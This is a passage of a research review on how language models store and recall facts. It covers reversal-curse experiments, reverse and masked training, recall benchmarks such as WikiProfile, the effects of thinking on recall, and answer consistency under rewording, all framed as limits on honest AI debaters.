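They invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and the employer's city. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person and trained small models from scratch on these texts. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the format, and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half. The training data included the biographies of this second half but no questions about them.

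The results depended heavily on how the biographies were written:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five reworded biographies, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

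Models trained on a single biography per person, written in a fixed order, could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but still failed most of the questions. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. The models encode these facts but cannot retrieve them in response to a plain question.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's attributes from the models' internal states at different points in the biography. In the single-biography model, the classifier could barely beat guessing on a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "born on this date, studied at this university, therefore worked at this company". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include those earlier facts. In the model that had read five shuffled and reworded biographies, the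 classifier could read all six attributes as soon as the full name had appeared.

This should help models trained on the web, where the same fact often appears in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies for some people improved the answers about people with only one. A model trained on many versions of celebrities' lives may therefore get better at retrieving facts about obscure people too. Mixing the questions and answers into the original training, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person.

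In another part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li tested reversal by giving models a person's attributes and asking for the name. Even in the easiest version, which listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, accuracy was near zero however the biographies were reworded or shuffled, as long as the name came first. Using larger models, training on millions of people instead of 100,000, and mixing questions into the original training did not help. Accuracy rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, which meant the question was no longer reversed.

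The two sets of results are consistent. Training on more varied text makes a fact easier to recall from the name that the text starts with, but 30 paraphrases that all start with "Oasis" only help with questions that name Oasis. To answer the Boardwalk question, the model needs training text in which the Boardwalk comes first.

### When written reasoning helps

A debater can work through intermediate text before answering. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much this helps with facts that a model has learned thoroughly, using models that could state nearly everyone's birth date and degree subject when asked directly.

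Even simple uses of these facts were difficult unless the model wrote them down first. After training on examples about 10,000 people, a model correctly identified whether a person not in those examples was born in an even-numbered month 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 94% when the model first wrote down the month. The gap was wider when the model compared two people's degree subjects using a made-up ranking of 100 subjects. After training on examples about 50,000 people, it scored 54% without writing the subjects down and almost 100% when it wrote them down first. Practice with written steps left its accuracy about the same when it had to answer immediately.

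Writing out the steps works in these tasks because the first step is an ordinary forward question. The model is given the person's name, recalls the birth month and writes it into the context, where it can use it in later steps. A reversed question instead gives the model the month and asks for the person.

Allen-Zhu and Li found one case where writing out intermediate steps let a model answer a reversed question. GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text for the new number. This works because online Bibles print the numbers both before and after the verses, so a model can recall the number from the text as well as the text from the number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* have no such numbers, and GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

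So written reasoning can get around a recall gap if the question brings to mind something that leads the debater to the answer. In the Boardwalk debate, this might be the city. If "the Boardwalk" brings Manchester to mind, the debater can start the list of bands mentioned earlier and check each band with a forward question. This route is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it, but it is a plausible reason to expect thinking to help more with well-connected facts than with isolated ones.

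### Training on reversed text

If a model needs to see facts in both orders, the direct solution is to train it on the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. They treat the backward version as a second language because a model can easily distinguish the two.

The model's accuracy depends on how the text is reversed. Reversing the order of all the words changes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model then struggles to produce the name in its normal form. In a test with made-up names, this method gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping each name intact while reversing everything around it gave 100% for both. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order also worked, as long as the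 chunks could be at least as long as the names.

Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented facts like those about Daphne Barrington. With ordinary training, the model never gave the right name when prompted with a description it had seen only after the name. With random chunks in training, it did so 99% of the time. Accuracy on the harder task of producing a description from a name rose from 4% to 70%.

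Reverse training was less impressive on facts about real people. Golovneva and colleagues trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters, using the same amount of computing for each. They trained one on two trillion tokens of normal text and the other on half as much text in both directions, keeping names intact in 5% of the reversed part to save computing. When asked to name a celebrity given a parent, the first model succeeded within ten attempts 3.9% of the time and the second 10.4%. This is a clear gain from a very low base. Models of this size recall little about celebrities' families in either direction. On the forward questions, which ask for a celebrity's parent, both models succeeded within ten attempts just under 4% of the time.

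A drawback of reverse training is that reading text twice leaves less computing for new text. Across a set of standard tests, the best reverse-trained model averaged 48.8%, against 49.4% for the ordinary model with the same computing budget. But reverse training does better where text is scarcer than computing, since an ordinary model that read the same trillion tokens only once averaged 47.5%.

The results on invented biographies are the most relevant to debate. A reverse-trained model could name the person 99% of the time when given all six attributes, but 0% of the time when given only the birth date. Birth dates are somewhat ambiguous, because the biographies allow only 67,200 different dates for 100,000 people, but a model with a perfect index of birthdays could still get about half of the answers right by picking one of the matching people. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the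 name comes after all the attributes in reversed text, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together, and a single attribute is not enough. A debater is often in this position, since an opponent's claim may mention the venue of a first gig and nothing else about the band.

### Giving each concept one representation

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that training on reversed text does not solve the underlying problem, because the model still does not learn that the original and reversed sentences state the same fact. They wanted to know whether transformers can learn this at all.

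Wang and Sun replaced the name of each person or thing with a single symbol, whose representation the model could adjust as it learned. They trained the model on six kinds of relation, with many facts given in both directions, and then tested whether it could reverse facts given in only one. Surprisingly, standard transformers with between one and 18 layers did well, scoring from 0.81 to 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 when the right answer is ranked first, ½ when it is second, ⅓ when it is third and so on.

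This complicates the explanation from asymmetric weights, because the 24-layer model of Zhu and colleagues also used single-token names and failed completely. Zhu and colleagues trained on 140 two-way pairs, while Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities for learning the rules and trained for three million steps. This large difference in scale may explain the different outcomes, though this is a guess. The toy table describes what a single update does and does not prove that a transformer can never learn to reverse.

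The ability vanished when Wang and Sun gave the symbols ordinary names. Each name now had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. Every standard transformer they tried failed to generalise. They suggest two causes:

- *Inconsistency*. The model represents Oasis in one way when it reads the name and in another when it is about to produce it, and does not connect the two.
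- *Entanglement*. Similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning something about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another.

To test the first idea, they built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next concept instead of the words of its name. This change alone produced substantial success at reversal, but deeper models did worse, and some scored close to zero when 20 entities shared each token. To test the second, they added a memory layer that keeps the representations of different names apart, which improved performance by a large margin.

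The combined model could also chain facts together inside its weights. On arithmetic puzzles with up to about 6,500 facts, it beat two reasoning models of the time, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had all the facts in their context. This is the most hopeful finding of the group for honest debaters, because it suggests that better designs could make stored knowledge much more flexible.

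However, it is far from a usable debater. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solutions rely heavily on human scaffolding. The designer must know in advance where in the network each concept appears. The memory layer is also built on the assumption that every name refers to a different thing, so it would interfere when one thing has two names, which is very common in ordinary text.

### Two entries for one fact

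Other fixes change the training task. The model fills in hidden, or *masked*, words and can use the text on both sides of the gap, instead of always predicting the next word. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what this training does inside the model.

They compared ordinary next-word training with two alternatives. The first was masked training of BERT, an older type of model that reads in both directions. The second, taken from Pan and colleagues (2025), trains a normal left-to-right model to predict a complete passage after reading a copy with some words hidden. The table gives the share of reversed questions each method got right on three sets of invented facts. Ordinary training scored close to zero on all three sets.

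| Invented facts | Masked training (BERT-style) | Masked passages, left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The percentages in the two columns can't be compared fairly, because in the last two rows they come from models of different sizes and types. A more useful result came when Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training without ever hiding the first name in a fact. For "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk", the model might have to fill in "the Boardwalk" but never "Oasis". Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% for every method and every set of facts in the table.

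So the fix depends on training the model on the reversed question, or something very close to it. Access to text on both sides of a gap does not help by itself. The requirement was even stricter for the BERT-style model trained on the symbolic facts, which succeeded reliably only when both names were sometimes hidden.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the successful models had stored the two directions as a single memory. They recorded each model's internal state just before it answered, and compared the states for a fact and its reverse. If a model had stored one fact that it could recall in both directions, these two states should have been closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were not. In the model trained on masked passages, facts about the same first name had similar states, but a fact and its reverse were far apart.

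That test is not decisive. The model is about to output "the Boardwalk" in one case and "Oasis" in the other, so the states should be some distance apart even if the model represented both as the same fact. Two distant states could still be related if the same step always led from a fact to its reverse. To partly address this, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish that step from the step between two different facts. In the model trained on masked passages, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same first name.

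Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods appear to store two separate entries, one for each direction. They note that their classifier can detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link might exist. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, and much larger models may organise facts differently.

If large models do store facts this way, a debater's success on one question is weak evidence that it can answer another question about the same fact. There are also more than two directions. A question about the Oasis gig could start from the venue, the city, the year or the other acts on the bill, and each starting point could need its own entry. Designers can train a model on the starting points they think of, but in a debate the opponent has some influence over which one the honest debater will need.

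## Tests of whether models can state facts they have stored

Experiments with invented facts show that recall can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails on real questions. Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so when it gives a wrong answer, they usually can't tell whether it never learned the fact or learned it but can't recall it.

### The WikiProfile benchmark

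Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to tell these two cases apart. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to pick out facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time. The same model wrote the questions, and a check with Google Search removed those with more than one plausible answer. For 237 facts, the strongest models had all failed at least one question, so the researchers reviewed these facts by hand and threw out 43. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

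One of the facts comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions are:

- Two that test encoding. Both show the model the article up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist.
- Four that test recall, without the article. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, whose name comes second in the article, and two *reverse* questions ask for the band.
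- Four that test recognition. These are the recall questions again, with four options to choose from.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on these questions, with and without *thinking* (text that a model produces before its answer). They collected eight answers to each question, about 4.5 million in all, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them. Using a Gemini model to write the questions and grade the answers could favour Google's models, but GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

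A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, not counting any that are vague or only partly right. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two encoding questions, which are always asked without thinking, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. This difference widens the gap between the two measures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9⁴, or about 66%, a gap of 33 percentage points even though all the questions are equally hard. Results on questions about the same fact are probably correlated, which makes the real effect smaller, but some of the measured gap must come from the definitions.

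### How often recall fails

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
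| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite encoding them. With thinking, they fail to recall 11–12%. This slightly understates the failures with thinking, because a fact counts as known if the model knows it in either mode, and models lose a few facts when they think.

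Although it is newer, GPT-5.2 encodes fewer of the facts than GPT-5 and also recalls fewer, with or without thinking.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma3 family that larger models store more facts but are not necessarily better at recalling them. Their numbers can also be read more optimistically. Without thinking, the smallest Gemma3 knows about 6% of the facts it encodes, the largest about 47%, and Gemini-3-Pro about 74%. The smallest model has few recall failures mainly because it encodes few facts.

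For debate, the results for each direction are more useful than the overall result, since a debater usually needs a fact in only one direction at a time. GPT-5 passes all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encodes, both direct questions for 82.9%, and both reverse questions for 74%. A debater like GPT-5 that answers without thinking would therefore miss about one in six encoded facts in the direction the article states them, and about one in four in the reverse direction.

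### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth of their pages, with rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encodes, it recalls 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For the strongest models, most of the difference now seems to lie in recall, whereas earlier researchers usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to models not having stored them.

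Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a better measure to show a larger effect. Obscure facts are probably also the ones a judge most needs a debater's help with.

Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Of the facts that the larger models didn't know, they failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% and both kinds for another 15–30%.

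GPT-5's gap of nine points is small next to the near-total failures on invented facts, probably in part because the web states many facts in both orders and because the reverse questions often contain an extra clue. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several right answers, so the benchmark's version also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could answer from her name without recalling anything about the festival. An opponent in a debate doesn't have to supply such a clue, so the benchmark may understate how much reversing a question hurts recall without one.

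Looking only at encoded facts could also bias the comparison the other way, in favour of direct questions, because the encoding questions have the same answers as the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder.

### Is the reversed fact missing or out of reach?

In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues reason that if a model had no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis, it should do poorly on the reverse question in any format. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

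However, a multiple-choice question lists "Oasis" as an option, so the model doesn't have to recall it from the Boardwalk. It can start from Oasis, recall the Boardwalk in the direction it learned, and check that this matches the question. A model that stored the fact only in that direction could therefore pass.

This explanation would reconcile the multiple-choice results with the training experiments. Berglund and colleagues found that training on a fact in one direction did not make the right name more likely in the other, but their models had to produce the name without a list of options. Results from Coda-Forno and colleagues make it less likely that a lack of examples explains the failure. Their symbolic facts had 40,000 possible sequences, and the training data left out only 200, the reversed forms of the test facts. Models given ordinary next-word training still answered almost none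 of those 200 correctly.

WikiProfile cannot settle the dispute, because nobody outside the developers knows which directions the training text contained. GPT-5's training text may have included both "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk, where Oasis played their first gig", so its success at recognition is not evidence that a model can learn a fact in one direction and recognise it in the other. A cleaner test would train a model on invented facts in one direction, then ask it multiple-choice questions in the other.

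In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe a person, company or product by one fact, without naming it, and ask which of several other facts is true of the same subject. This is a useful comparison because the multiple-choice options do not contain the missing name. A control version includes the name in the question. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than the models in WikiProfile, and let them reason before answering.

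Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 98.5% of the time for popular actors even without their names. For obscure actors, removing the name lowered its accuracy by 16.7 points to 61.7%, and GPT-5.4's by 20.6 points to 56.9%. So multiple choice helps much less when a model has to work out the name itself, as the forward-link explanation predicts. These results only weakly support that explanation, though, because the version without names requires two steps while the control requires one.

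Whether the reverse link is missing or only hard to reach, the honest debater would fail to think of Oasis when the opponent names the Smiths, but accept Oasis once somebody mentions it. If the link is hard to reach, more thinking or better training might let the debater reach it directly. If it is missing, the debater needs an indirect route, such as the list of bands, or developers need to train the model on the missing direction.

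### Answers that a model never produces

A multiple-choice question shows whether a model can pick out an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also looked for signs of the answer in the model's internal states. They used three open models with 7–9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they did the following:

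1. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.
2. They scored every distinct answer in several ways. Some scores used the probability that the model would write the answer, and another used the probability that the model would call it true when asked. The last came from a simple classifier that read the model's internal state. They had trained this classifier on other questions.
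3. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The classifier gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "BMW Group" 0.065. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs by the model's probability of writing it, in five by the model's own judgement, and in all eight by the classifier.

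Across the three models, the classifier's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's output. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The model's own judgement of an answer also did better in every test than the probability of the model writing that answer. This suggests that models are better at recognising answers than at producing them, which fits the WikiProfile results.

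For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling, one of the checks that might reveal a debater's missing counterarguments, would miss these facts.

The classifier can select the correct answer only if it is among the sampled answers. On average, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly when they took the most likely word at each step. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, the classifier would have reached 32.0%.

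It is unclear how far this evidence applies to the debaters people would use today. The models were small, and Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording because the experiment was expensive. A classifier can also find information that the model cannot use when it writes. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models might be able to state some of this hidden knowledge in a different context. The Volvo question, for instance, might be easier in a conversation about buses.

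### How thinking helps

Thinking helps models recall facts, and it helps most where recall is weakest. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not know without thinking, and less than 20% of the facts that the model did not encode. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

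It is not obvious why thinking should help with such simple questions. Working out where a band first played does not take a chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

- *More varied answers.* Thinking might make a model try more answers, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right.
- *Inference.* The model might derive the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there.
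- *Easier recall.* Thinking might help the model reach a fact it has already stored.

More variety could produce an occasional correct answer but could not make a model reliably correct, yet models trained to think did become more reliable. Inference should also work for facts the model never encoded, but the gains there were much smaller. Calderon and colleagues therefore favour the third explanation. They acknowledge that inference is hard to rule out, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

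Models without this training gained less. When asked to reason step by step, Gemma3 models were more likely to get at least one answer right but became less consistent. A debater may need specific training before thinking reliably improves its recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking switched on and off. They asked each model 2,000 factual questions from two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model in both collections, in some cases almost doubling it. So thinking can bring up answers that 100 attempts without it would miss. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

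They proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first is a *computational buffer*, meaning that producing more text gives the network more steps of computation, whatever the text says. To test this, they replaced the model's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the gain came from the length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

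The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thoughts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of a similar length. In one example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal only after reading a list of the first nine.

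The researchers attribute most of the benefit to priming, but priming's share may depend on how many attempts the model gets. Ordinary thinking averaged 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the two collections, only slightly better than the meaningless sentence had achieved on a single attempt. A debater that makes one attempt per turn might therefore get much of the benefit from extra computation alone, although the two sets of figures come from different analyses.

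Priming has a drawback, because the model can recall false facts as well as true ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each train of thought. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the final answers were right when every fact was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but still there.

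Keeping only the attempts in which every stated fact was true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This calculation relies on a search engine to check the facts, and a debater who had one could often look up the answer instead.

Models also don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved their recall, although such models do not need it for mathematics or programming. They have apparently learned to reason through problems without learning how best to retrieve stored facts.

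The newest models still have recall gaps. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources give more than one account. Kimi-K3 ranked first. The most common failure was recalling one of the accounts and leaving out others. In the Qwen3.5 family, thinking raised the share of complete answers by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points in models with 9 billion parameters or more, and slightly lowered it in the two smallest.

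When an opponent defends one account of an event, an honest debater may remember that account and see nothing wrong with it, but fail to recall the source that disputes it. A test that accepts any one correct answer would not detect this incomplete recall.

### Training models to recall

Developers can also train a model to recall facts better without thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model had to answer immediately and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so the model could not improve by memorising the answers.

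Training raised the accuracy of three models with 7–8 billion parameters by about 27% on average, in relative terms, across three of the four sets of questions. On Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. A model with 72 billion parameters went from 34.6% to 49.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers and taking the most common of 32 answers both gave much smaller gains.

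Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others, except the very hard SimpleQA. Learning what kind of answer a particular set requires might therefore explain some of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Yang and colleagues then checked which facts the training had recovered. Before training, they had sampled 128 answers to each question. They looked at questions that the model first got wrong, and counted how often the right answer had appeared in the samples:

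- If it had appeared 9–16 times, training fixed about 52% of the questions.
- If it had appeared at least 65 times, training fixed about 84%.
- If it had never appeared, training fixed 6–13%.

The last group shows that an answer can be absent from 128 samples and still be recoverable. However, most of the answers in this group were not recovered, and the experiment cannot distinguish facts the model never learned from facts that training failed to bring out.

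Training seems mostly to make answers the model could already produce more likely. A trained model did as well in one or two attempts as it had in 16 or 32 before training. With 256 attempts, the model without this training did almost as well as the trained one. Such training would be useful for a debater, which can't give the judge many guesses.

Training only on the hardest questions, those whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples, produced about 83% of the full improvement, although these questions made up only about 18% of the training data. The model makes many more attempts during training, and occasionally one produces the correct answer and earns a reward. The method works only if this sometimes happens. On SimpleQA, where the models scored 4–5% before training, training produced no meaningful improvement.

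Debate training is also reinforcement learning, so it might improve recall as a by-product. If a debater wins by remembering Oasis, training makes it more likely to remember similar facts next time. This is an inference, and debate is a harder setting for two reasons. First, a debater's reward comes from a judge who may be wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues already had the correct answers. Second, if neither copy of the model ever recalls Oasis, training cannot reinforce recalling it. Their experiment also did not test reversed questions separately, so it is unclear whether this kind of training would close the gap between directions.

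### A debater that thinks before it speaks

A debate could give each side time to think in private before every turn. On the WikiProfile figures, this would raise the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 can recall in the reverse direction from 74% to about 93%. The difference is larger when an argument needs several facts. If it needs five, and the debater's chances on each are independent, the debater recalls all of them 22% of the time without thinking and 70% of the time with it. Rare facts are harder. Gemini-3-Pro recalls about 83% of the rare facts it encodes when it can think, which would give it all five only 40% of the time. (These are illustrations, and a debater can often win with fewer facts.)

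The tests are easier than a debate in one respect, because they give the model the question. A debater isn't asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, but hears the opponent claim that it was the Smiths and has to notice that the claim is worth checking. Calderon and colleagues make the related point that a model that saves compute by thinking only when necessary has to recognise when its first answer is not good enough. A debate protocol could solve this problem by making the debater question each of the opponent's claims, but that would not help with omissions, where there is no claim to question.

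Thinking could also bring false facts into the debate. A debater that misremembers where the Smiths first played might confidently attack a true claim, and a judge who cannot check the venue might believe it. If true facts in the context make the right answer easier to recall, a series of plausible false statements from the opponent might also make a wrong answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues studied only errors that the model made in its own thoughts, so the effect of an opponent's errors is a conjecture.

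Thinking may be most useful where a protocol removes context, as prover-estimator debate does in its last round. A prover that can think before answering could rebuild some of the missing context by writing down related facts.

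## Tests of whether answers survive rewording

The same fact can come up several times in a debate, worded differently each time. The opponent makes a claim about it, the judge asks about it, and in cross-examination a separate copy of the debater answers a question the opponent has worded. An honest debater has to recall the fact each time and give matching answers, or the judge may think it is lying.

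### Agreement and accuracy

A model is *consistent* under paraphrase if it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning. Researchers can score this by comparing the answers for every pair of wordings and calculating the share of pairs that agree. With n wordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers need to score accuracy separately, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording.

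Suppose a model answers four versions of the Boardwalk question:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
| What well-known group made its live debut at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
| The Boardwalk hosted the first concert of which famous band? | Oasis |
| Which famous band first performed live at the Boardwalk? | The Smiths |

Four wordings make six pairs, and the answers agree in three of them, so the agreement is 50%, while the accuracy is 75%. If the model had said "the Smiths" three times and "Oasis" once, the agreement would still be 50%, but the accuracy would be 25%. If it had said "the Smiths" every time, the agreement would be 100% and the accuracy zero. A judge who doesn't know the right answer can measure the agreement but not the accuracy.

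Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences covering 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. A consistent model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same name. They measured consistency on the 31 relations with only one right answer, and made the task easier by having the models choose from a list of possible answers.

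The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of rewordings. It got 48.1% of facts right on a standard wording, but only 29.5% right on every wording. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than on facts that it never got right (48.1%), so some of its inconsistency probably came from guessing.

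### What happens to individual questions

Newer models are much better at answering questions, but their answers still change with the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and the researchers discarded any paraphrase that was too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Human reviewers compared about 1,250 paraphrases with their originals and judged that 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning.

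The models always took the most likely next word, so the differences did not come from random sampling. For each question, Faghih and colleagues labelled every answer and found the most common label across all the wordings (the majority vote). These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Questions | Right on original wording | Change in accuracy with majority vote | Majority label differs from original | Any two wordings get different labels |
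|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | −3.5 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Rewording the SimpleQA questions barely changed GPT-4.1's average, because the number it stopped answering correctly was close to the number it started answering correctly. Still, nearly a third of the questions got conflicting labels. These individual results matter more for debate than the average does, because a debater that forgets the decisive fact in one debate isn't helped by having remembered a different fact in another.

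The labels are an imperfect guide to the conflicts a judge would see. Answers to the factual questions are labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". If a model says "the Smiths" and then "Joy Division", both answers are labelled incorrect, so they don't count as a conflict on this measure, though a judge would notice one. If it says "the Smiths" and then declines to answer, the labels conflict even though the model has not directly contradicted itself.

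Removing random sampling also doesn't remove a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "Oasis" a 51% chance and "the Smiths" 49%, and a new wording reverses the two figures. Its top answer changes even though its probabilities have hardly moved. GPT-4.1 probably gave its top answers nearly equal probabilities on some of the questions in the table, and it might have given varying answers to a single wording of those questions if the researchers had sampled at random.

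GPT-4.1 is well over a year old, and newer models may do better. Among six Qwen 3 models, larger ones were more consistent, and so were those that reasoned at length before answering. Even with reasoning, many answers flipped.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact?

Some researchers think that models appear sensitive to wording mostly because their answers are graded badly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. They compared traditional automatic scoring with grading by a language model that checks whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

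On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics, where traditional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

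This is good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the problem. But Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each set, with each question asked under all 12 versions of the instructions. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, the model was right under some versions and wrong under others, which rigid matching can't explain because people did the grading.

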